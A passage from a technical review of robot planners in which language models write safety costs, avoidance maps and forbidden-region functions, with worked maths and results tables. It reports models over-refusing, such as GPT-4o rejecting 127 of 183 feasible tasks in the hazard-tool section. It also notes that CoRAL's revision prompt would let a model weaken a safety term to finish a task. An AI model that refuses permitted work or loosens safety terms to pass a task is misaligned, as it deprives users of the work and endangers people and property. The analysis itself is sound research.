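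The optimiser trades off the penalty against the other terms in the total cost. Suppose a 0.6 m route past some boxes twists the wrist so that the cup tilts by 40 degrees at ten of the poses the optimiser checks. With a weight of 100, the tilt adds about 219 to the cost of the route. A 0.9 m detour with a tilt of 5 degrees has a total cost of only 0.9, so the optimiser chooses the detour. If the boxes block the detour as well, the tilted route may have the lowest cost of those left, and the optimiser then returns it. ReKep also checks the path costs while the arm is moving and goes back to an earlier stage if one fails, but this happens only after the cup has tilted.

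If the model swaps the two keypoint numbers, the rule is reversed, so an upright cup has a cost of 1.985 and an upside-down cup has a cost of −0.015. The optimiser would then turn the cup over as far as the arm's joints allow. Choosing the wrong keypoints was one of the model's common errors in Huang and colleagues' tests.

Those tests covered seven tasks on real robots with one or two arms. The robots succeeded in 44.3% of trials with costs written by the model and 68.6% with costs specified by people. In the tea-pouring task, success required keeping the teapot upright until the pouring stage, and the robot managed this in three of ten trials with the model's costs and eight of ten with people's. The tracker caused the largest share of failures, so bad code does not account for all of them. The tea task also gives little evidence that the model would think of the upright rule unaided, because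 the prompt includes pouring tea as an example and states that the teapot must stay upright to avoid spilling.

### Measuring object parts

A few points may describe a shape poorly. *GeoManip* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the code all the visible 3D points on an object part, such as a knife's blade. To cut a carrot, the model first writes in plain language that the blade should be at right angles to the carrot. It then writes code that finds the direction in which the carrot's points spread furthest and compares it with the direction that the flat of the blade faces.

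Tang and colleagues keep the distinction between sub-goal and path costs but define the costs differently. Their costs reach zero only when the relation holds exactly. In this style, the cup rule could be

$$5\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

where θ is the tilt. The cost is 0.02 at 5 degrees and 1.17 at 40. The optimiser now has some reason to correct even the small tilt, although it may accept the tilt to save movement elsewhere. It first finds the final pose, then adjusts several points between the start and the end to reduce the path costs. A brief violation between two of these points could go unpenalised.

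In four simulated tasks with five trials each, GeoManip succeeded in 60% of trials and ReKep in 20%. On a real arm, GeoManip succeeded in 65% of 40 trials. OpenVLA, a network that turns images and instructions into actions, succeeded in 15% after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations per task. The samples are small, and the trials measured task completion, not hazard avoidance.

### Rewriting the cost after a failure

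The costs so far mostly describe where objects should be. When a robot has to push an object or tip it over, the right motion also depends on weight and friction, which a camera cannot measure directly. *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) tested whether a language model can write costs for such tasks and correct those costs when they fail.

A VLM first estimates each object's mass and friction from an image, and these numbers go into a simulated copy of the scene. GPT-4o then writes a Python cost function and marks regions where the gripper should touch the object. The planner is a sampling-based controller called MPPI. It makes 256 random variations of its current plan, simulates each for 32 steps, and adds up the cost *S*<sub>k</sub> of each one. It then averages the variations with weights

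$$w_k=\frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}}.$$

With λ = 1, three variations with costs of 1, 2 and 5 get weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the new plan stays close to the lowest-cost variation. The software adjusts λ automatically because the size of the costs depends on the weights the language model chose for the cost function. Ten times a second, the arm carries out the first step of the plan and the planner starts again. Like STOMP, MPPI does not need the gradient of the cost function.

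One task is to pick up a cutting board that lies too flat to grasp. The arm has to push it until the handle sticks out over the table's edge, then lift it. The generated program that Cicek and colleagues show for this task calculates how ready the board is for grasping. While readiness is low, the cost favours pushing and penalises sideways drift, rotation and lost contact. As readiness rises, the cost shifts smoothly towards reaching the handle and lifting.

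If several attempts fail, the model can correct the physical estimates, for instance by raising the estimated mass when the board moves less than the simulation predicted. It can also use the current code and a record of the last five steps to rewrite the cost function, and explain the changes. When a robot repeatedly failed to flip a box against a wall, the model increased the weights on the box's angle and on contact with the wall, explaining that both had been too low. Stored past successes serve as starting points for similar tasks.

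The table shows successes out of ten with a simulated arm:

| Method | Cutting board | Pick box | Pick in clutter | Constant force | Flip box | Flip against wall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Language to Rewards | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert cost, one stage | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Expert cost, several stages | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
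| CoRAL without revision | 0 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| CoRAL | 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub> are trained networks that output actions directly. Cicek and colleagues used released versions without training them on the new contact tasks, so the networks' low scores on those tasks are unsurprising.

Without revision, CoRAL succeeded in 25 of 60 trials, slightly fewer than the 29 for Language to Rewards. Revision raised its total to 50. Most of CoRAL's advantage therefore came from correcting failures, some of which were caused by wrong friction estimates rather than bad cost code. Cost functions that an expert wrote in several stages still did better, with 57.

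On a real arm, CoRAL succeeded in 46 of 60 trials, including four of ten with the cutting board. A motion-capture system supplied the objects' positions in these trials, which removed a major source of error. In simulation, giving CoRAL exact positions, with no other change, raised its cutting-board successes from five to seven out of ten.

None of these tasks includes a rule about protecting something else in the scene. The prompt lists terms to include, such as distance to the goal, contact, alignment, force and effort, but does not mention hazards. CoRAL is good evidence that a model can write and repair cost functions for difficult motions, but only indirect evidence that a model can write the laptop rule.

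### Terms that must always be present

The model may also leave out something that every motion needs. To address this, *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) fixes part of the cost in advance. Its robot has wheels and no arm. When a user tells the robot to follow a path or keep away from people, the model writes a new cost, but the prompt requires it to include hand-written terms for acceleration, turning and speed. Collision avoidance is a separate constraint that the model cannot change.

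The separation proved useful. The model wrote ten programs for each of six instructions, and its success rate was 90% or 100% on each. But one program minimised the distance to the nearest person when it should have maximised it. With that cost, the robot would drive towards people, and only the collision constraint would keep it from hitting them. An arm could use the same arrangement, with a required term for gripper speed, although engineers would have to know in advance which terms every task needs.

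### Errors that reach the robot at once

The main objection to all these systems is that a mistake can affect a real robot immediately. A planner can act on a bad cost within seconds of the model writing it, whereas a bad reward program first produces a bad policy in simulation, where someone may notice it. Language to Rewards and CoRAL simulate motions before the robot makes them, but they score the simulations with the generated cost, so the scores cannot show that the cost is missing a term.

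Supporters reply that the code is short and readable, and that the model can quickly rewrite it. The experiments support the claim about rewriting. Revision doubled CoRAL's successes. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues report that changing the weights takes about 3 seconds and writing a new cost function takes about 7. In a demonstration by Tang and colleagues, a banana slipped from the gripper, and a user uploaded a video of the failure. The model added a cost term that favoured gripping the banana near its centre, and the next attempt worked.

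But these corrections all came after a failure or a user's complaint. Dropping a banana does little harm, but the first failure of the laptop rule could destroy the laptop. Some errors would not trigger a revision. Cicek and colleagues note that flawed costs produce persistently high totals or motion that does not match the current sub-goal. Omitting a safety term causes neither, because it lowers the total and makes the task easier.

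Revising a cost could also weaken a rule. CoRAL's prompt for rewriting a cost gives the model "full freedom to compute any cost that helps" with the task. In the wall-flipping example, the model increased several weights but also relaxed the required angle of the box, which was reasonable there. But if a safety term kept the robot from finishing, the same prompt would allow the model to reduce that term.

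The evidence on readability is mixed. Cicek and colleagues found generated costs in which one weight was 1,000 times another, so the smaller term had almost no effect on the plan. They then asked the model to justify its weights and keep them within a similar range, typically 0.1 to 10. A reader can check the weights in the code, and those in the cutting-board program they print run from 0.001 to 32, outside that range. But the program is about 75 lines long, which makes it much harder to review than the cup function.

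Published cost code can contain mistakes. Tang and colleagues' paper includes a function, given to the model as an example, that is meant to keep a knife parallel to the table. It loads the points on the blade and the table but calculates both directions from the table's points. The code runs without an error, but the cost is always 5 however the robot holds the knife, so it gives the optimiser no guidance.

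A safe-distance formula in *Hey Robot!* has a similar problem. As printed, it compares the squared distance to a person with the safe distance, so a setting of 1.5 m would correspond to a distance of 1.22 m. The printed condition also penalizes the robot for being beyond that distance, which may be a misprint. When Martinez-Baselga and colleagues told the simulated robot to stay at least 1.5 m from pedestrians, its closest approach averaged 1.16 m over ten runs. The formula might explain part of the shortfall, but so might the trade-off with other costs, since the 1.5 m rule was a cost rather than a constraint.

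All five systems used GPT-4 or a version of GPT-4o, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. A few test values would expose the knife and distance errors, as with the spin penalty in *Eureka*. Tilting the knife in simulation would show that its cost never changes, and placing a person 1.3 m away would show that the distance rule treats this as far enough.

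## Maps of where the robot should not go

The cost code written for a single motion mostly describes relations between a few objects, such as a spout above a cup, but the laptop rule is about a region of the room. Supporters of avoidance maps therefore argue that a language model should mark dangerous areas directly, with high numbers in a 3D grid of the space the arm moves through.

The grid has to be three-dimensional. Lee and colleagues showed this by also marking risk on the pixels of a camera image, where the marks landed on the visible surface of the laptop and missed the air above it, through which the cup travels.

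### How VoxPoser fills its grid

Huang and colleagues built *VoxPoser* in 2023 with GPT-4. Instead of one long program, the language model writes several short ones that call each other, and the prompt for each job contains 5 to 20 worked examples. For an instruction such as "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", the system works like this:

1. A planner program splits the instruction into sub-tasks, such as grasping the handle and pulling the drawer open.
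2. For each sub-task, a composer program calls the map-writing programs it needs and passes each one a description in words.
3. Each map-writing program calls the object detector, which returns an object's centre, the grid cells it occupies and the average direction its surface faces. The program then writes numbers into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, called voxels.
4. Software spreads these numbers out, because the generated code often marks only a few voxels. On the map that attracts the gripper, a distance transform gives every voxel a value based on how far it is from the target. On the avoidance map, a Gaussian blur makes the cost fade smoothly around the hazard.
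5. The planner rescales both maps and adds them together, with a weight of 2 for attraction and 1 for avoidance. A greedy search then builds a path by stepping again and again to a nearby voxel with a lower cost.
6. The arm moves to the first point on the path, and the planner starts again, five times a second.

The model can also write maps for the gripper's rotation, its speed, and whether it is open or closed. The search does not use these maps, and software applies their values along the finished path. A speed map can make the arm slow down near a vase without changing its route.

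Huang and colleagues explain that the language model's code stays the same throughout a sub-task, so the software stores it and reruns it on new camera data instead of running the model again for each new path. The map therefore follows a vase that someone moves, but it does not change if someone puts a wine glass on the table, because the stored code does not cover wine glasses.

With the functions that VoxPoser offers the model, the laptop rule could look like this:

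```
grid = get_empty_avoidance_map()
for laptop in detect("laptop"):
    set_voxel_by_radius(grid, laptop["position"],
                        radius_cm=20, value=1)
```

This code puts a ball of high cost around the laptop's centre. Before blurring, the ball covers part of the table beside the laptop, where a cup does little harm, but leaves the air 30 cm above the keyboard free. The model can also edit the grid directly, and two different lines inside the loop would fit the rule better:

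```
    x, y, z = laptop["position"]
    grid[x-17:x+17, y-12:y+12, z:] = 1
```

If each voxel is 1 cm wide, these lines mark a column over a 34 × 24 cm laptop, up to the top of the grid.

### Why a wider hazard can protect less

In VoxPoser, the language model chooses which voxels to mark and how high a value to give each one, but people set the blur and the two weights. These choices interact when, for example, the target lies straight ahead of the gripper and a hazard sits directly between them.

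Suppose the software divides the distance to the target by 100 voxels, so that it runs from 0 to 1. With a weight of 2, each voxel of progress then lowers the cost by 2/100, or 0.02. Suppose also that the hazard, after blurring and rescaling, has a height of 1 at its centre. At a distance of *r* voxels from the centre, it adds

$$e^{-r^{2}/(2\sigma^{2})}$$

to the cost, where σ sets the width of the blur. This curve is steepest at *r* = σ, where a step towards the hazard raises the cost by about 0.61/σ.

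| Blur width σ (voxels) | Steepest rise per step | Fall per step from progress | Net change per step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.020 | +0.041 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.020 | +0.010 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.020 | −0.005 |

With σ = 10, the gripper can get to about 22 voxels from the hazard's centre. Another step forward would raise the cost, so the search has to turn aside or stop. With σ = 40, every step forward lowers the cost, so the gripper passes through the centre, where the avoidance map has its highest value. The behaviour changes at about σ = 30.

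Widening the blur to keep the arm further away also makes the hazard's slopes gentler, because its height stays at 1. Past the tipping point, the hazard no longer stops the arm. Doubling the avoidance weight would make the hazard stop the arm again at σ = 40, because the steepest rise would then be 0.030. The tipping point also depends on how the software rescales distance. If it divided by the grid's longest diagonal, about 173 voxels, each step forward would gain only 0.012, and the tipping point would move to about σ = 53.

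Part of the problem is the greedy search, which compares only the next few voxels. A planner that added up the cost of whole paths could compare the straight route with a detour before the arm moved. Greedy search can also get stuck. It can easily get around a single round hazard, because a small step to the side lowers the cost, but several hazards arranged in a horseshoe can form a pocket where every neighbouring voxel has a higher cost. Huang and colleagues note that their approach resembles potential field methods, older planners that steer a robot by attraction and repulsion and are well known for getting stuck in this way.

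Rescaling can also erase numbers that the language model chose. If the software rescales the avoidance map so that its highest value is 1, a lone hazard gets a height of 1 whether the model wrote 0.2 or 5. With several hazards, only the relative sizes of the model's numbers matter. Suppose the model gives a vase a value of 1 and a laptop 0.2. With σ = 10, the steepest rise near the laptop is 0.012, which is less than 0.02, so the arm carries the cup over the keyboard. If someone removes the vase, the laptop's value rises to 1 and the arm turns aside, even though the rule and the laptop's position are unchanged.

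The blur width can vary by hazard. In Lee and colleagues' risk field, a model also specifies the distance over which the risk should fade for each pair of objects, typically 3 to 20 cm.

### What VoxPoser achieved in 2023

Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser on a real arm with five household tasks, ten times each. They then repeated the trials while pushing the arm, moving objects, or undoing part of the work, for example by pulling a drawer open while the arm was closing it. In the comparison system, the same kind of language model called simple ready-made actions, such as moving to a position or opening the gripper.

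| Task | Ready-made actions | Ready-made actions, disturbed | VoxPoser | VoxPoser, disturbed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Move and avoid | 0/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Set the table | 7/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Close a drawer | 0/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| Open a bottle | 5/10 | 0/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Sweep up trash | 0/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Total | 24% | 0% | 88% | 70% |

Only the first task tested avoidance. The arm had to move to the top of one object while staying away from another, and the team picked both at random from a list that included an apple, a mug and a pair of headphones. The 9 successes out of 10 show that a map can turn a spoken request to avoid something into a suitable path. They don't show whether the model would recognise a danger, because the instruction always named the object to avoid. The ready-made actions included no way to move around an object, which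 is probably a large part of why they scored zero.

A larger test in simulation used coloured blocks, 13 tasks and 2,766 different instructions. It compared VoxPoser with both the ready-made actions and a neural network trained to produce cost maps. Some instructions and objects had appeared in the prompts or the training data, and others were new. In tasks that combined a movement with a spatial condition, VoxPoser succeeded in 76.7% of trials with new instructions and new objects, compared with 25% for the ready-made actions and 0% for the trained network. Even with familiar instructions and objects, the trained network succeeded in only 53.8% of trials, compared with 77.5% for VoxPoser.

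Three of the 13 tasks resemble safety rules. When the gripper had to stay at least a set distance from a block, VoxPoser succeeded in 85% of trials with familiar objects and 90% with new ones. When the gripper had to change speed near a block, the success rates were 100% and 95%. When it had to push one block while keeping that block away from another, the rates were 45% and 55%. A map shows where the pushed block should go but does not predict how it will slide. VoxPoser therefore needs a separate physics model, and for pushing it had only a simple one.

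The robot had more trouble with doors and fridges. In simulation, when it followed paths from the maps alone, it opened a door in 6.7% of trials and a fridge in 18.3%. When it used those paths as a starting point and spent less than three minutes learning how the objects moved, its success rate rose to 88.3% for the door and 91.7% for the fridge.

Huang and colleagues also traced the causes of failure in simulation, where they could replace the detector or the physics model with exact information. VoxPoser made fewer task-specification errors, meaning its maps were wrong less often than the ready-made actions' settings or the trained network's cost maps. On the real arm, most errors came from perception. The detector was sensitive to how objects lay at the start and had trouble with object parts such as handles. This breakdown covers only failures to do what the instruction asked, so it would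 not count a hazard that neither the user nor the model mentioned.

The planner also computes a path only for the end-effector, the gripper end of the arm, so the elbow can knock over a vase that the gripper avoids. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that planning for the whole arm would probably be better.

### Hazards that the instruction does not name

Xie, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested VoxPoser independently in *ForeSay* and showed how much it depends on the wording of the instruction. They ran the official code in simulation but replaced GPT-4 with GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model. The arm started with an object in its gripper and had to place it in a basket, and in most scenes other objects stood in the way. A placement counted as safe if nothing else moved by more than 10 mm or turned by more than 15 degrees.

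VoxPoser placed the object safely in 142 of 264 trials. It did not build an avoidance map in any of them, although the software had given it the names of the obstacles. The composer program creates an avoidance map only when instructed to, and the instruction was only to place the object in the basket. Switching to a newer model did not change this.

Xie and colleagues then added a phrase such as "while avoiding the milk" in the scenes with obstacles. The code now built the map every time, and safe placements in those scenes rose from 73 to 99 out of 168. The 95% interval for this 15-percentage-point gain runs from −2 to 33, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. In 18 of these trials the program stopped with an error, usually because the planner found no path. The arm also followed each path to the end, so the test left out replanning, one of VoxPoser's main strengths. Allowing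 up to three plans per trial made almost no difference.

In *IMPACT*, Ling, Owalekar and colleagues tried to avoid having to name hazards. Their system asks GPT-4o to score every object in an image of a cluttered scene from 0 to 10, with higher scores for objects that would tolerate contact less well. In one scene a toy bear got 4 and a glass bottle 9. Software writes each score into the voxels that the object occupies, gives the table and shelves a fixed 10, and passes the map to a standard planner. The arm may then push the bear aside to reach a salt shaker, a route that a planner that forbids collisions would reject. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* uses a coarser scale, sorting 18 obstacles for simulated mobile robots into three levels of caution.

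In 20 simulated scenes, IMPACT succeeded in 63% of trials, while the same planner succeeded in 38% when it had to avoid all contact. Success meant reaching the target without long or costly contact and without shifting a fragile object too far. However, the most fragile objects moved about the same distance on average, 6.1 cm with IMPACT and 6.3 cm without it.

The way the planner adds up costs may weaken the scores. It adds an object's score once for every path point inside that object, and Ling and colleagues cap the total at 10. A path with two points inside the bear totals 8 and is allowed, but a third point brings the total to 12, which exceeds the cap. Whether a path is allowed therefore depends partly on how closely the planner spaces its points. To protect fragile objects, the team added a separate rule that keeps the path away from anything with a score above a threshold.

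IMPACT's map assigns costs to touching objects, so the air above a laptop's keyboard has zero cost. The map would not stop a robot from carrying a cup over the laptop.

### Choosing from fixed hazard rules

A system from November 2026 marks the air above the laptop but gives the model less freedom than VoxPoser does. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, give a VLM an image of the scene, the user's instruction and a fixed set of tools. One tool rejects the task. The others each name a spatial relation to avoid:

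- `avoid_above`
- `avoid_below`
- `avoid_inside`
- `avoid_between`
- `avoid_collision`

If the user asks the robot to move a coffee cup next to a laptop, the model should call `avoid_above` with the cup as the moving object and the laptop as the hazard, without writing any geometry or weights.

Ordinary software turns the call into a map. It collects 3D points on the laptop from a depth camera and, for `avoid_above`, extends them upwards to a fixed height, which forms a pillar. For `avoid_collision`, it uses the points as they are. The software then counts the points in each voxel and blurs the counts to get a density ρ at every position. From the density it calculates

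$$\Gamma(\mathbf{x})=1+\frac{\ln\bigl(\rho_{\text{ref}}/\rho(\mathbf{x})\bigr)}{\kappa}.$$

Here ρ<sub>ref</sub> is the density that marks the hazard's edge, and κ controls how far the hazard's influence reaches. Γ is 1 at the edge, lower inside the hazard and higher outside. With κ = 2, Γ is 0.65 where the density is twice ρ<sub>ref</sub>, 1.35 where it is half, and 2.15 where it is a tenth. The team sets ρ<sub>ref</sub> to a fraction of the median density of the hazard's points, and a smaller fraction moves the edge outwards.

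A map blurred with a Gaussian is almost flat far from a hazard, so it gives a planner little information about direction or distance. Taking the logarithm solves this because the logarithm of a Gaussian depends on the square of the distance, so Γ keeps rising as the cup moves away.

A safety filter uses Γ to steer the held object around the hazard. VoxPoser instead uses a weight to trade off avoiding the hazard against progress towards the target. To account for the held object's size, the filter draws a box around the object, calculates Γ at the box's corners, the centre of each face and the middle, and uses the lowest value. A cup can therefore count as above the laptop even when the gripper is still beside it.

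The map comes from a single image taken before the arm moves. If someone moves the laptop during the arm's motion, the pillar stays at the laptop's old position, whereas VoxPoser would update its map.

### Results with hazards and without

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues tested the system on a simulated arm in three scenes with an avoidable hazard and three similar scenes without one. Each scene had ten random layouts, and the team ran each layout three times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the arm finished the task without entering a hazardous region:

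| Scene | Collision avoidance only | Model sees task only | Model reads scene description | Model sees image and uses tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open a drawer near a plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.0 |
| Move a cup next to a laptop | 10.0 | 46.7 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Move a dripping raw steak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.6 |
| Drawer, no hazard | 100 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 100 |
| Cube next to a laptop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
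| Steak, no hazard | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 90.9 |

The full system averages 81.4% overall, but half of the scenes contain no hazard. In the three hazardous scenes it averages 65.9%, compared with 3.3% for collision avoidance alone.

The image seems to matter most when the instruction leaves out the object at risk. Given only the words "move the coffee cup next to the laptop", a model could infer that coffee might damage the laptop, and the arm finished safely in almost half of the runs. Without the image, the model never produced a safe run in the drawer scene, where the instruction omits the plant, or in the steak scene, where it omits what the juices might drip on.

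Avoiding hazards made some tasks harder to finish. With the filter, the arm delivered the dripping steak in 76% of runs, while every other method delivered it every time by carrying it through the hazardous region. In the safe steak scene, the full system failed in 9% of runs, while simple collision avoidance always succeeded. Even with the filter, an average of 2.5% to 7.5% of the object's path in the hazardous scenes lay inside the hazardous region.

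The team ran two of the hazardous tasks on a real arm, five times each. The full system moved the cup safely in all five runs and the steak in four, while simple collision avoidance was safe in one run of each task. These results agree with the simulation, but five runs are too few to give a precise success rate.

The rejection tool is for dangers that no route can avoid, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, a fork on a toaster, or soap in a mug that someone will drink from. All five tested versions of the system rejected these tasks in 96 of 96 trials. A system that rejected everything would score the same, so the false rejections are more informative. With an image but no tools, GPT-4o rejected 127 of 183 tasks that the arm could have done safely. With a written scene description and the tools, it rejected 54. Only the version with both the image and the tools rejected none.

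### What the fixed tools miss

Before these experiments, Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared seven VLMs, once with an ordinary prompt and once with the tools. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Missed hazards, prompt | Missed hazards, tools | False rejections, prompt | False rejections, tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 7.5 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
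| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

With the tools, GPT-4o's false rejections fell from 79.8% to zero, and it also missed fewer hazards. The team used GPT-4o in all the robot experiments, partly because it costs less than most of the newer models.

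The results were less favourable for the other models. Four of the seven made no false rejections with the ordinary prompt, so the tools could not reduce that error. Missed hazards rose for four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they went from fewer than one in a hundred to almost one in four. A false rejection leaves a task undone, but a missed hazard means there is no pillar above the laptop for the filter to enforce.

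The tools did reduce false alarms for some of these models. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues also report F1, a score that combines missed hazards and false alarms. Their figures imply that about 66% of the hazards Claude Fable 5.1 reported with the ordinary prompt were real, compared with about 90% with the tools. For GPT-6, the share rose from about 90% to 96%. Both models became more selective and missed a few more real hazards as a result. Both Gemini models also became more selective, but they had little room to improve because at least 95% of their reports were already correct.

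The extra misses may occur because the model can report a danger only if it fits one of the five relations. In an ordinary prompt, a model can write that a candle should not stay under a shelf for long, but none of the tools includes time. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues leave hazards that grow with exposure, or that depend on earlier actions, to future work. This would not explain all the misses, since the relations could describe the test scenes. Some models may be worse at calling tools than at writing answers.

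The comparison suggests that the best interface depends on the model. Fixed tools made an older model usable, and their output is easy to turn into geometry. An engineer who switches to a newer model should measure missed hazards again, because they can increase even when the F1 score rises.

### A map that keeps up with a moving scene

VLMs often take seconds to answer, which is a long time when people are walking past. *RECAST* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this delay for a four-legged robot that walks indoors and outdoors, rather than an arm. A VLM judges which ground is suitable, which objects are risky, which direction to prefer and which gaps the robot can pass through, and software combines the answers into a cost map. While the robot waits for new answers, faster vision programs find the same kinds of ground and object in each new image, so the map can follow a pedestrian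 without another call to the VLM.

On a real robot, RECAST reached its goal in 77% of 35 runs, compared with 46% for the best earlier method, but it still had collisions in 29% of its runs. In simulation, removing the map of the current image lowered success from 78% to 66% and raised collisions from 22% to 33%. Cho and colleagues say the main weakness is that the vision programs miss some objects.

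RECAST also discards any path whose riskiest parts score below a minimum the team set, based on the current map. If no path is left, the robot stops. In one outdoor scene, the robot stood still because a person blocked the pavement and the user had told it never to step on the grass. By contrast, in a test by Seffo and colleagues with a simulated wheeled robot, VoxPoser marked a raccoon as a set of unsafe voxels but still planned a path through the kitchen.

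## Prohibitions instead of costs

Seffo and colleagues argue that a safety rule should make dangerous regions impassable. A planner that only minimises cost still picks a route when all of them are dangerous. If a yes-or-no function removes the dangerous regions from the map, a search that has tried every remaining route can report that no safe path exists. Their system, STPR (Safe Trajectory Planning with Restrictions), has a language model write such functions for a simulated wheeled robot.

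### Can a cost do the same job?

Whether a hand-set cap would let a cost map rule out a path depends on what the cap limits. Suppose a planner assigns a cost of 1 to each metre of path and adds 10 for each metre above the laptop. A 0.7 m path that crosses 0.1 m of the laptop costs 1.7, and a 2 m path that avoids the laptop costs 2. A cap of 3 on the total cost allows both, so the planner takes the lower-cost path, over the laptop. A cap of 1.8 rejects only the safe path. Any cap on the total that is low enough to reject the dangerous path also rejects the safe one, because the safe path has the higher total.

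A cap on the cost of each cell does work as a prohibition. If the planner may never enter a cell with a cost above 0.5, it has to go round or stop, much like the four-legged robot in *RECAST*. But the map is then a constraint function stored as a grid, and someone still has to choose the threshold. In a system like VoxPoser, which rescales its maps, the threshold would also no longer correspond to a fixed level of danger, because a lone hazard always peaks at 1, however minor it is.

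Another reply is to make the penalty very large. Suppose no path in the room is longer than 50 m, and entering the forbidden region adds 1,000 to the path's cost. A search that finds the true minimum will then enter the region only if no other path exists. A total cost above 1,000 shows that the path enters the region, and one extra line of code can reject it. For this kind of search, the objection applies only to planners that omit this check.

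Many robots use planners that do not find the true minimum. MPPI, the sampling-based controller described earlier, averages random variations of its current plan and gives the cheaper ones more weight. If every variation incurs the same penalty *M*, the penalty cancels out:

$$\frac{e^{-(S_k+M)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-(S_j+M)/\lambda}}=\frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}}.$$

The controller then chooses among forbidden paths by how well they reach the goal, whether *M* is 10 or 10 million.

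*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* tests wheeled robots with an MPPI planner that heavily penalizes entering any obstacle, including areas that a user has described in words. In a simulated home gym, the planner found no way around the forbidden exercise area and collided. In a simulated hallway, it slowed down and then drove over the rug it was supposed to avoid. A real robot with this planner steered around an area marked with caution tape but hit a physical obstacle.

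The team then added a safety filter to the same planner. The filter calculates the states from which the robot can no longer avoid a forbidden area, and takes over before the robot reaches them. With the filter, the robot followed every rule in all three scenes. The filter intervened 24% to 62% of the time, depending on the scene. The comparison shows that a high penalty alone may not be enough, but it does not isolate the effect of forbidding rather than penalizing, because the filter also allowed for disturbances that the planner ignored.

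### How STPR creates imaginary obstacles

STPR leaves the choice of path to a standard search algorithm and uses the language model only to define the forbidden region:

1. The prompt tells the model that it is a robot in a house, gives the relevant positions and measurements, and states what the robot must not do. It ends with the first line of a Python function and a description of its output. The function takes a point's coordinates and must return `True` if the point is forbidden.
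2. The model, Llama 3.1 70B in the main tests, completes the function. It also writes a function that returns a box large enough to contain the whole forbidden region.
3. Software picks random points in the box and keeps those for which the first function returns `True`, up to 1,000 points per rule. It samples points from walls and furniture as well.
4. The search discards any position that lies within the robot's radius of a stored point. The points from the rule therefore act as imaginary obstacles.

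For a hole in the floor, the function could be as simple as this:

```
def is_in_constraints_hole(x, y, z):
    margin = 0.3
    return (abs(x - 2.0) < 0.5 + margin and
            abs(y - 1.5) < 0.5 + margin)
```

Seffo and colleagues tried two search algorithms. A* extends routes across a grid, from each cell to its eight neighbours, and tries the most promising ones first. If it runs out of routes, no path exists on that grid. RRT* grows a tree of random positions through continuous space. It cannot prove that no path exists, so it stops after a set number of attempts. The chance that it has missed an existing path shrinks exponentially as that number grows.

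### Four scenarios in a simulated house

The tests took place in a simulated house with a kitchen, living room, garage and utility room. The robot's sensors could not detect the hazards. In each scenario, the team chose a start and a goal so that the ordinary route between them broke the rule.

| Rule | Region that the generated function forbids | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a security camera's view | The part of the room within the camera's range and viewing angle | No path |
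| Avoid a hidden hole | The hole and a margin around it | A detour |
| Stay out of the kitchen if an animal is there | The area around the kitchen entrance | No path |
| Keep away from a fireplace's heat | A hemisphere around the fireplace | A detour through another door |

With either search algorithm, STPR gave the correct result in all ten runs of every scenario. The same algorithms never succeeded without the generated rules, and models that drew the path themselves rarely succeeded, except in the hole scenario. A run took 12 to 18 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

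The ten runs in each scenario repeated the same prompt and layout, so together they are closer to four tests than to forty. Seffo and colleagues also tried other language models, and each worked either every time or never. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, failed in all four scenarios. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on code succeeded, but the team had to adjust the prompt because the model's programs left out some Python imports.

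### What the search can guarantee

The search avoids only the sampled points, which may not fill the forbidden region. With 100 points per rule instead of 1,000, STPR failed every run of the camera and fireplace scenarios. It still succeeded in the hole and kitchen scenarios, where the forbidden regions were much smaller.

A rough calculation shows why size matters. Suppose the forbidden region is a hemisphere with a radius of 3 m, the robot's radius is 0.25 m, and a route straight through the middle has 12 positions half a metre apart. The search checks for stored points within 0.25 m of each position. Together, these checks cover about 1/144 of the hemisphere's volume, so the chance that they find none of *K* points is

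$$\left(1-\frac{1}{144}\right)^{K}.$$

The route has a 50% chance of looking free with 100 points, and a chance below 0.1% with 1,000. A search tries many routes, so with 100 points it will probably find a gap.

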